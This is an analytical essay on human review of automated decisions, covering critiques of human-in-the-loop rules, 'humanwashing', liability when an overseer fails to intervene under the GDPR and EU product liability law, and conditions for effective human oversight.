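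Most experiments are too short to show how habit affects reviewers. Stevenson (2018), cited by Darapaneni and colleagues, found that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when a risk tool was introduced, then drifted back towards their earlier practice. They became more independent of the tool, though their decisions may not have improved. A tool's influence can also grow with use. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who received recommendations required less evidence for a positive answer than those who received none, and their threshold shifted further as they used the system. Their overall performance stayed the same, so an employer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the shift.

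Nearly all the systems in these studies gave a score, a grade or a short diagnosis, whereas many current systems write a summary of the file and reasons for their recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people trust an output more than they should, but found no study that had tested this directly. Summaries may also make errors harder to catch. The hotline staff caught the faulty scores because they had heard the call and could look up the original records, but someone who reads only an AI summary of both would have only the information the system picked up.

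Current systems are also more accurate at many tasks, which leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct but no fewer correct outputs to wrongly override. The clinicians who read the knee scans were the most successful reviewers in the table, because they corrected ten wrong outputs for every right one they overrode. If they kept the same detection and false override rates with an AI that was wrong only 1% of the time, they would correct about seven errors in 1,000 scans and introduce about seven new ones.

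## Does a human reviewer lend legitimacy to a flawed system?

A reviewer who corrects few errors can still influence whether an organisation uses a system. A council worried that software will wrongly refuse people housing benefit may buy it anyway if council officers have to approve each refusal. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight encourage governments to make this choice, and so legitimise systems that nobody should have adopted.

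### Green's argument

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm. Seven, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human input.

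Green compares each kind of rule with research on how people use algorithms. Restricting solely automated decisions leaves out many of the most controversial systems, because judges and child-welfare staff already make the final decisions. Letting officials depart from the algorithm helps only if they know when to do so, and Green concludes from the experiments that they mostly don't. Policies that call for meaningful input don't define it, but they imply that reviewers should understand the algorithm and weigh everything relevant. Green objects that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that people give extra weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without noticing.

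Green starts from the empirical premise that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and infers that the policies do harm as well as failing to help. Officials and the public believe that a person will catch the errors, so they accept a system they would otherwise have questioned, and the reviewer takes the blame when the system goes wrong.

His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases but let judges consider the score in sentencing if they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

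Green finds this contradictory, because a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and it can improve sentencing only by changing some. It is less contradictory than he suggests, since a score can tip a close case without being the only reason for the result. But the court did rely on judges' discretion to approve a tool it had doubts about. Green thinks it should have asked whether the tool was good enough to use. By the same reasoning, he thinks the owners of any algorithm that needs frequent overrides should improve or abandon it.

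### Does the conclusion follow?

Green's premise is too strong. He acknowledges that staff on the Allegheny child-welfare hotline caught many faulty scores, and the clinicians who read knee scans caught most of the AI's errors. But his argument would still hold if reviewers caught errors in some workplaces and not in others, because an agency that had never tested its own reviewers would have no good reason to rely on them.

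Green's conclusion also requires that people believe reviewers work, and that this belief leads them to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. He shows that agencies and vendors cite human discretion when critics challenge them. Allegheny County's human services department, for example, wrote that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" given its staff's willingness to use their discretion, a reassurance that turned out to have some basis. But an agency may have bought a system to save money and mentioned its staff only afterwards, to defend the purchase. Green also chose the American risk tools partly because they were controversial, and anyone defending a controversial tool will point to whatever safeguards it has.

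*Loomis* is better evidence, because the court allowed judges to use the score only if they exercised their own discretion. Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar effect. If a loan officer is meaningfully involved in a decision, the bank doesn't need an exception to the article's ban on solely automated decisions, even if the scores haven't improved.

The AI Act fits the argument less well. Human review does not take a recruitment tool out of the high-risk category, and the provider must also meet requirements on data quality and accuracy. Green mainly objects that legislators regulated some systems they should have banned. Before the Commission published its proposal, 62 civil society organisations called for bans on uses such as biometric mass surveillance. The proposal allowed most of the uses they listed and classed them as high-risk.

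The final Act bans more, including systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits (Article 5). That ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Here a person's role helps to make a system lawful, but only together with independent evidence.

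Green also argues that even if reviewers caught every error, their presence would make it harder to oppose systems that are unjust when they work accurately, such as facial recognition for police surveillance. This is probably true, but it applies to any improvement. Better training data would also weaken the critics' case, and so would the public approval process that Green himself recommends. If a safeguard works, people are right to have more confidence in the system. Those who object to a system's purpose need a ban, whether or not anyone reviews its outputs.

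### Reviewers for show

Some organisations include human reviewers who have almost no chance to affect the result. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) calls this "quasi-automation", in which people merely rubber-stamp the decisions of an otherwise automated system. One example is software that uses booking records and social media data to pick out airline passengers for police searches. An officer formally decides whether to search someone, but a border guard in the EU has an average of 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, according to the EU border agency Frontex. The police also use the searches to check whether the software is targeting the right people, so an officer who ignored its suggestions would deprive them of that information.

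Wagner considers it highly unlikely that officers ignore the system's suggestions. He bases this on conversations with people who know the system and has no count of the suggestions that officers rejected.

Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation: the reviewer has little time, has inadequate qualifications or support, has incomplete information, has to adapt to a system that should serve her, has too little authority to change decisions, rarely changes them, or bears heavy legal liability. To Wagner, heavy liability suggests that the organisation wants somebody to blame. Wagner et al. (2025) also ask what options the reviewer has, since she may be able to approve or reject an output but not to request more evidence.

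In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Wagner told a Canadian parliamentary committee that organisations may have a person look over an automated decision for three to five seconds in order to evade regulation. Such motives are hard to prove. He suggests that Facebook employed content moderators partly to give an impression of human control, but accepts that they may also have done work that software could not yet do. In some organisations, reviewers may approve decisions without real scrutiny simply because the organisation set careless targets.

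Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for situations in which people wrongly believe that a human is deciding. A skeuomorph is a design feature that has lost its original function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. In their example, a clerk at a vehicle registration office tells a driver that she needs a paper insurance card, not a digital one. The driver argues because she thinks a good reason might persuade him, but he has no power to make exceptions. She spends her effort on someone who cannot help her, and she may not look for someone who can.

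Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also see a danger to public debate. Citizens who think that officials are deciding have no reason to ask whether they want those decisions automated. This argument gives some support to Green's conclusion without relying on his premise about error rates, because the public can lose its chance to object even if the system is accurate.

Having a person present a machine's conclusion is not always objectionable. Many people would want a person to tell them that they are dying, even if a machine made the prognosis. Appearances also affect public confidence in the courts, which is why American judges must withdraw from a case if they merely appear to be biased. An organisation deceives people when its use of a person falsely implies that she considered the case or could have changed the result.

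Marketing can create the same false impression. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the careless use of "human in the loop" with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They also object to the image of a loop. In robotics the loop is real, because sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can be part of that circuit. A lending system takes in information and produces a decision, but the decision does not normally return to the information's source.

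Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. A vendor that cannot answer has given its customers no reason to feel reassured. A better metaphor would not solve the problem of humanwashing, since "our staff review every decision" can mislead customers just as much. Wilson and colleagues do not measure how common humanwashing is.

### Does a human make a decision seem fairer?

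Several experiments are relevant to whether people trust a decision more because a human was involved. In a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, participants read about decisions made by a manager or an algorithm. They considered the two about equally fair at tasks such as scheduling shifts, but the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

In 2022, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin asked people to rate the legitimacy of public decisions from short descriptions. The descriptions varied in the importance of the decision, the data used, the number of errors and the oversight. People considered algorithmic decisions more legitimate if there was a human in the loop, even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. The effect was greatest for important decisions, such as those about parole.

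Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia compared human and AI judges in the same year. Participants thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer, but the gap narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret. The preference for humans seemed to come more from a belief that they would be accurate and thorough than that they would listen better.

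These results support Green's point about a false sense of security. If people trust human involvement because they expect it to improve accuracy, a reviewer who does not improve accuracy leads them to trust the system more than they should. But participants were judging imaginary cases, so their ratings do not show whether a council would buy a system because of its reviewers, or how someone would feel after losing her own benefit.

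### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A society might still want human judgement even if it corrected few errors. Reuben Binns defended it in 2020 as a way to achieve individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its merits instead of generalising from other cases. An algorithm trained on past applicants may give an applicant a lower score because she was unemployed for two years. A human reviewer can learn that she spent those years nursing a dying parent and decide that this matters, even though nobody thought to include it in the data.

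Individual justice can make decisions less consistent, because one officer may give weight to a story that another ignores. Green points out that governments adopt algorithms for consistency and then add people for flexibility, without deciding how much of each they want. Some rules also leave no room for individual judgement. If the law makes eligibility depend only on income, an officer is not allowed to consider a dying parent, even if he sympathises.

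Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and may never be, and that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted. They also think that human and machine decision-making are hard to combine, so their argument supports letting a person decide more than it supports having a person check a machine's decision.

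Recent progress in AI weakens part of this defence. A language model can read the applicant's letter about her parent and recommend an exception, so automated systems can now consider facts that their designers left out of a form. Whether a person would judge the letter better is now partly a question of evidence.

Another defence of human judgement, from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, is that equality requires judgement to be reversible, meaning that those who judge could also be judged. An officer who refuses someone's benefit may one day have to claim it himself, but software never will. This argument concerns the relationship between two people, so it would hold even if the software made fewer mistakes.

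Being heard and being able to contest a decision also matter for reasons other than accuracy. Someone may want to explain herself to the person judging her, even if the decision stays the same. To contest the decision, she also needs someone who will consider her objection and has the power to change the result.

These defences do not justify a token reviewer. An officer who approves a refusal after a few seconds has not considered the applicant's circumstances or listened to her. To rely on these defences, an organisation would have to show that its reviewers paid attention to people and could respond to them. Some reviewers might do this without reducing the error rate, and they would fail Green's test.

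### Huq's case against the right

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, does not think any of these reasons supports a general right to one. He writes mainly about American public authorities but treats Article 22 of the GDPR as the most important example of such a right. Because people design and train every algorithm, he thinks the right makes sense only if it requires a person to act after the machine has classified someone. He then asks why this timing should matter.

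He finds the argument from dignity unpersuasive. A benefits claimant may find it humiliating to reveal her problems to a powerful stranger who might dislike her, and she may prefer a machine that does not judge her in that way. He also doubts that mercy is a good basis for the right, since nobody is entitled to mercy.

Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that this is troubling. But people whom the system correctly refused can also ask for review, and the reviewer has to tell them apart from people refused by mistake. Wealth and education may affect who asks. If the reviewer wrongly reverses a refusal, the home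 may go to someone who does not qualify while another family waits.

Human review may therefore add more errors than it removes, which Huq calls "undue process". His example is federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges, and differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions.

Huq proposes considering a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The system would at least have to use sound training data and meet common industry standards, and audits could check it. Repairing a system helps everyone it would have misjudged, while a successful appeal may help only one person. In 2020 he would still have left many court cases to people, because he thought machines would be unable to make ethical judgements for the foreseeable future.

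Taylor herself might gain little from this right. A background check that is correct in 98 cases out of 100 could still refuse her because it confused her with someone else. Huq replies that an error alone does not prove that the system wronged her, and notes that criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions. But a convicted person can appeal. Taylor is also well placed to notice the mistake because she knows her own history, whereas an auditor who studies overall error rates may never open her file.

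Huq accepts that reviewing individual cases might help reveal wider faults, so individual review and system-wide regulation can work together. EU law already has some of both. The AI Act sets an accuracy requirement, which applicants cannot invoke themselves, and the GDPR gives people a right to human review.

### Which aims the two articles serve

Article 22 of the GDPR grew out of a concern for dignity and participation. Its third paragraph still reflects that concern by letting people be heard by a reviewer who can consider circumstances the system ignored. Counting corrected errors would therefore miss much of the article's purpose.

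However, Article 22 of the GDPR never guarantees an applicant both a human decision and a hearing. It gives her a right to be heard only if a machine made the decision, although national law may offer both for some public decisions.

Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to reduce risks, so the evidence about reviewers' performance matters more here. Even a conscientious overseer fails to achieve that purpose if she does not reduce the risks. She might never look at an individual applicant's file.

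Human dignity is a fundamental right in the EU, so an overseer might protect it by stopping a system that treats people degradingly. But the overseer does not give each applicant the individual judgement that Binns defends. If experiments show that overseers in a particular workplace rarely catch errors, the provider and deployer cannot defend their oversight by saying its real purpose was to let people be heard.

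### If the alternative is no reviewer

A practical objection to Green's argument is that organisations might run the same systems with no reviewer if the law did not require human involvement, and that a reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors is better than none.

Whether this is right depends on what the organisation would otherwise have done. Suppose a council's system wrongly refuses 80 of every 1,000 applicants, and a reviewer reverses 20 of those refusals without making new mistakes. If the council would have used the system anyway, the reviewer has spared 20 people a wrongful refusal. But suppose caseworkers used to wrongly refuse only 45, and the council replaced them because it trusted the reviewer to catch the system's errors. Applicants are then worse off overall, with 60 wrongful refusals instead of 45, even though the reviewer still helps 20 people.

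Both situations are plausible. The Dutch data protection regulator found that Uber suspended drivers without any human involvement, even though Article 22 was in force. A company with strong commercial reasons to automate would be very unlikely to stop automating if the law no longer required a reviewer. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, by contrast, could have barred the use of the COMPAS score in sentencing.

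Green would make an agency justify both the system and its proposed human oversight before adopting it. He would accept an algorithm with little or no human involvement if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, but would leave the decision entirely to people if the algorithm is untrustworthy and discretion matters. He does not want governments to reject all algorithms or to remove human oversight in every case.

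This is a good answer for public bodies, because legislators can forbid them to use a system until they have justified it. It is less convincing for banks and employers, which do not normally need public approval to buy software. Until legislators create a similar rule for private companies, weakening the existing requirements for human review could leave many people subject to the same flawed systems without a reviewer.

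Requiring human review can also discourage automation. Huq notes that a right to a human decision makes it harder for the state to use its powers, and the same applies to a company. The strength of this effect depends on what regulators accept as review. An employer may decide that a tool that proposes rejections is not worth buying if recruiters must spend ten minutes reviewing each one. If regulators accept 36 seconds, the employer still saves most of the time it hoped to, and it can tell applicants that a person reviewed every rejection.

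## Who is responsible when the overseer does not intervene?

Suppose a hospital treats 60 patients overnight with AI-controlled insulin pumps, and one doctor oversees them all. A faulty sensor makes one pump deliver far too much insulin. The doctor's screen shows the dose and a green status light, but not the sensor reading. She has a working stop button but does not press it, and the patient suffers brain damage.

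Responsibility for this could mean paying a fine, compensating the patient or deserving moral blame, and a different person or organisation may be responsible in each sense. The hospital may owe compensation even if none of its staff deserve blame, and a doctor who does deserve blame may never pay anything.

### Fines and other penalties

Under the GDPR, the controller pays the fine. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen more than €14 million for not making sure it could regularly erase tenants' data it no longer needed. A Berlin court closed the case because it read German law as requiring the authority to first attribute the offence to one of the company's managers or representatives.

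The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Case C-807/21* (2023), holding that companies are liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of their business and on their behalf, and that authorities must be able to fine them directly. Pingen (2024) notes in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* that the infringement must still be intentional or negligent. Lauwereys (2026) reports in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* that a Berlin court upheld the fine in June 2026 but cut it to €900,000, partly because the company had cooperated.

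Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller, so a regulator that finds 1,600 rejections approved without being read does not have to work out which recruiter approved each one. A recruiter could become a controller herself if she used applicants' data for her own purposes, such as looking up a neighbour, but she would not become one by approving files too quickly. The AI Act's fines for failed oversight fall on providers and deployers, and an employee is normally neither. A self-employed doctor who uses a diagnostic system in her own practice is both deployer and overseer, so a fine could reach her.

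National law can hold employees responsible more easily. In Germany, for example, an employer may discipline or dismiss an overseer who neglects her work. Labour courts limit what she must repay: nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually the full loss for gross negligence or intent. If a public official wrongly harms a citizen, the state normally pays and can recover the money from the official only for gross negligence or intent. Criminal law offers less protection, and a doctor whose negligence injures or kills a patient can be prosecuted.

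German law can also penalise whoever appointed the overseer. A provision quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union makes it an offence for a business owner to negligently fail to take supervisory measures that would have prevented a punishable breach or made it harder. Those measures include carefully selecting and monitoring supervisors, so the provision seems to cover an employer that assigns oversight to someone who cannot do it. However, the German court that referred the case said such a failure is extremely complex and often impossible to prove.

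### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation from a controller for damage caused by an infringement. In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lawyer had told the legal database company juris to stop using his data for marketing, but it kept sending him leaflets. The company replied that it had a procedure for objections and that an employee might not have followed instructions.

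The Court held that a controller cannot escape liability just by blaming an employee. The controller has to ensure that its staff apply its instructions correctly, and it avoids liability only if it proves that no breach of its own duties caused the damage. Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) suggests that a controller might succeed if the employee had acted outside her duties and on her own account. An employer whose recruiters each confirmed 800 rejections in a day could not escape liability by showing that its policy told them to read every file.

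The rejected applicant still has to prove an infringement. She can do so if nobody read her CV and no exception to Article 22 applied, but a recruiter's poor judgement alone does not breach the GDPR. She may therefore have a better claim against an employer whose recruiters never reviewed her application than against one whose recruiters reviewed it badly. This is consistent with the purpose of Article 22, but it means Article 82 is not a general remedy for poor oversight.

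She must also prove that the infringement harmed her, because the breach of a right is not damage in itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires no minimum level of seriousness, so provable distress could be enough. To recover lost salary, she would presumably have to show that a proper review would have got her the job, which is difficult if 2,000 people applied. The award can compensate her but not punish the employer. An employer that subjected 1,600 people to a sham review may therefore pay very little if only two of them sue.

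### Is a system that nobody can oversee defective?

The patient could rely on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), also called the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable even if they were not at fault. It treats software as a product and an AI provider as a manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

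Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves to establish liability. The patient's injury qualifies, but a wrongly rejected job applicant or a family refused benefits will usually have no claim. The Directive therefore offers little help with many of the decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR covers.

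Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that EU or national law requires. The Directive has no specific rule on human oversight, but courts must consider the product's design, its instructions and how people can be expected to use it, including foreseeable lapses of concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the manufacturer could foresee that one tired doctor would watch 60 pumps, it could not avoid liability by telling her in the manual to stay alert. The missing sensor reading would strengthen the patient's case, because even an alert doctor could not have seen the fault.

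A breach of Article 14 of the AI Act could make the defect easier to prove. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the harm she suffered. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, breaching the AI Act's safety obligations can trigger this presumption. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, so breaching it should trigger the presumption in the patient's case, though the manufacturer could rebut it. But Article 14 applies to AI in medical devices only from August 2028, so for a pump sold in 2027, the patient would have to rely on medical device law or on the safety that the public can expect.

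The patient must also show that the defect caused her injury. The manufacturer might argue that the doctor would have missed the overdose even with a better screen, and the experiments on human reviewers make that plausible. But courts must presume causation if the harm is of a kind that typically results from the defect, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a causal link is likely.

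The manufacturer has a stronger defence if it argues that the pump was safe and the hospital made oversight impossible. If the screen showed every sensor reading and the instructions allowed no more than ten patients per doctor, the hospital's decision to assign 60 would look like the main cause. But if the manufacturer knew that hospitals routinely exceeded the patient limit, a court might treat this as foreseeable and expect the pump to have an automatic dose limit.

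### Does the failure to override reduce the maker's liability?

If the pump was defective, the manufacturer must compensate the patient in full, even if the doctor failed to stop it. Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council directive rules out a reduction when a defect and a third party's act or omission together caused the damage. After paying, the manufacturer may try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. Full liability to the patient gives the manufacturer a reason not to design a product whose safety depends on perfect human attention.

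However, if the injured person was also the overseer, a court may reduce or exclude the manufacturer's liability if that person's own fault contributed to the damage. A patient who manages her pump at home and carelessly ignores an alarm could lose part of her compensation, as could a factory worker who failed to press the stop button before a defective robot injured her. A lapse of concentration may help to show that the product was defective, because the manufacturer should have foreseen it, and still reduce the award if the court considers it negligent.

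### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Claims outside the GDPR and the Product Liability Directive depend mainly on national law, under which a claimant usually has to prove fault, damage and a causal link. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* recounts that Parliament asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed to keep national fault rules and make it easier for claimants to prove their case.

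Under the European Commission's proposal, courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose relevant evidence. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. On certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. Such faults included designing a system that people could not oversee effectively, and failing to monitor or suspend a system as the AI Act required. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

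This presumption was poorly suited to failures of oversight because it applied only if the defendant's fault had probably influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one. If a hospital assigns too few doctors to monitor a faulty pump, the pump still calculates the same dose, but nobody stops that dose from reaching the patient. To rely on the presumption, a claimant would have had to argue that earlier monitoring would have led someone to repair or switch off the pump before it produced the harmful output.

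The proposal also excluded cases in which an AI system only advised and a person made the decision. The Commission reasoned that the damage could then be traced to a human act, so proof would be no harder than without AI. This reasoning is doubtful if the person follows nearly every recommendation, because the claimant may need to know how the system produced the advice and whether anyone checked it. Wilson and colleagues argue that the exclusion encouraged organisations to describe a system as having a human in the loop without explaining what the human did.

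The proposal never became law. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. That May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A benefits applicant who received bad advice through an official would probably have gained little from the directive. The withdrawal mainly hurts people who were harmed by a system without a human decision in between and who have no product liability claim.

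| Route to compensation | Who pays | Harm covered | If the reviewer failed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 82 | Usually the controller | Financial or other damage from a GDPR infringement | The controller cannot escape by blaming her alone |
| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, and sometimes others in the supply chain | Injury, and damage to private property or data | No reduction, unless she is the injured person or someone for whom that person is responsible |
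| National fault rules | Whoever was at fault, and often their employer | Varies by country | Her failure may itself be the fault |

### The moral crumple zone

A hospital may pay all the compensation and still tell the press that its doctor made a mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the doctor's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that the nearest human in a highly automated system may absorb the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

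One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Working from misleading information, the operators misunderstood what was happening and wrongly reduced the emergency cooling.

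The doctor is in a similar position. An investigator will find that her stop button worked and that she never pressed it. But with 60 patients, she has on average one minute an hour for each, even if she does nothing else. If the overdose becomes dangerous within half an hour, it can happen entirely between two checks. Checking more often would not have helped, because the screen hid the faulty reading. She also could not stop pumps as a precaution, because patients need insulin. Blaming her for the injury would treat her as a moral crumple zone.

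If an alarm had sounded and she had silenced it to finish a private phone call, she would have had the information and the time to act. Blaming her would be reasonable, even if the manufacturer had also designed the pump badly. The idea of a crumple zone draws attention to misplaced blame, but does not determine how much blame a particular person deserves.

An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard that can be. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. American investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking when Uber's software was driving, and that software did not alert the driver to brake. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.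 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez, the driver, had more real control than the doctor, because she could have seen the road by looking up. But Uber had given her a job in which long periods without problems made inattention likely, and it had removed a safeguard against this. Vasquez and Uber both contributed to the death, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

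### When a power to override makes someone answerable

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more precise test for when people have "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems, such as weapons and self-driving cars. They argue that the system must satisfy two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing, and that it is not enough for a person to be present or able to press a button.

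Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A patient's falling blood sugar is a reason to give less insulin. A system that tracks this reason reduces the dose when her blood sugar falls, whether the software or a doctor makes the change. In the example, neither the pump nor the doctor could respond, because the sensor was wrong and the screen hid the reading.

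Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The doctor knew she was in charge, but she had no way of knowing that a green light could hide a faulty sensor. An engineer who knew about the fault, or a manager who knew nobody could watch 60 pumps, would fit this requirement better.

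These conditions concern control over a system as a whole and do not directly settle who is to blame for one missed intervention. But they suggest that, for the power to override to make an overseer answerable, she must have been able to recognise the problem, had enough time to respond, known what her intervention would do, and understood that intervening was her job. If any of these was missing, an investigator should ask who was responsible for its absence. Sometimes that is the overseer herself. For example, a doctor who skipped the training, or who turned off the alarms at the start of her shift, cannot excuse herself by saying she did not notice the overdose.

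A harder case is an overseer who knows she cannot do the job and accepts it anyway. She might deserve some blame for not warning anyone, but less if she would have lost her post for refusing. If she did warn the hospital, its managers cannot claim they did not understand the risk, which gives investigators a reason to trace the injury to them.

Tracing may also lead to several people or to nobody. The engineer may have understood only the sensor, and the manager only the staffing. If nobody was in a position to understand how the two could combine, the hospital did not have meaningful human control over the pumps on this account, whatever the doctor's job description said. The hospital may still owe the patient compensation. Strict liability under the Product Liability Directive is useful here because the patient doesn't need to find a blameworthy individual.

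### The case for naming one person

Many managers would say naming an overseer makes the system safer. If everyone is vaguely responsible, each person may assume someone else is checking. A doctor who knows she will have to explain her decisions has a reason to pay attention, and the patient's family knows whom to ask. On this view, excusing overseers too readily would encourage carelessness.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 industry professionals who work with AI in Ireland and the UK for *Trust and Transparency in AI*, and ten raised the need for clearer lines of responsibility. Three observed that people regard the system's provider or developer as accountable. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, so these counts are weak evidence about industry as a whole. Clarifying responsibility also would not necessarily make the overseer responsible.

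Experiments lend some support to the argument for naming one person. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. However, this was a laboratory task in which participants could check the automation against better information.

A 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. It works best when people know before they decide that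 they will have to explain how they reached their judgement to an audience whose opinion they do not know.

Blame after an accident rarely meets these conditions. If the doctor knows her managers want her to trust the pumps, she can guess that trusting them will be easier to defend than overriding them. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer studied a similar problem in 2021 by asking 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no comparable protection.

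The participants judged imaginary cases, so the study does not show how doctors behave. But it suggests that the threat of blame does not encourage acceptance and rejection equally. Clerks in the Polish job centres who expected to answer for every change made very few, which is consistent with this. An overseer who fears blame mainly for overriding the system may examine each case more carefully and still leave a doubtful output in place.

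Naming the doctor therefore makes sense for things she can notice and change, such as an alarm on her screen. It would not have given her the missing sensor reading or fewer patients. A named manager who had to justify, before the shift, assigning 60 pumps to one doctor could have done more to prevent the injury.

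## What would give overseers the ability as well as the authority?

The doctor watching 60 insulin pumps had the authority to stop any of them. She lacked a screen that showed the fault, and time to look at each patient. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs before her oversight can reduce risk, and they arrive at four conditions:

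- causal power: she can change what the system does, or what happens as a result;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would help;
- self-control: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while taking account of everyone's interests.

Oversight is effective only if all four conditions hold to a degree that suits the task. On this account, three of them (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) also make a person morally responsible.

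### What the law leaves to the organisation

Sterz and colleagues compare their conditions with the AI Act. The table also includes Article 22 of the GDPR, as regulators interpret it.

| Condition | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Left mostly to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can change the decision | Override and stop functions, and authority to use them | Whether using the power harms her career |
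| Epistemic access | The reviewer considers all the relevant data | Instructions, interpretable output, training | Facts that the system lacks |
| Self-control | Nothing express | Awareness of automation bias, and "necessary support" | Workload, breaks and other duties |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing express | Almost nothing | Targets, rewards and conflicts of interest |

Both laws deal best with causal power, though some organisations still assign oversight to people who have none. In 2020 the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Lack of power may also affect how well people think they understand a system. In an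 experiment on responsibility for a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome.

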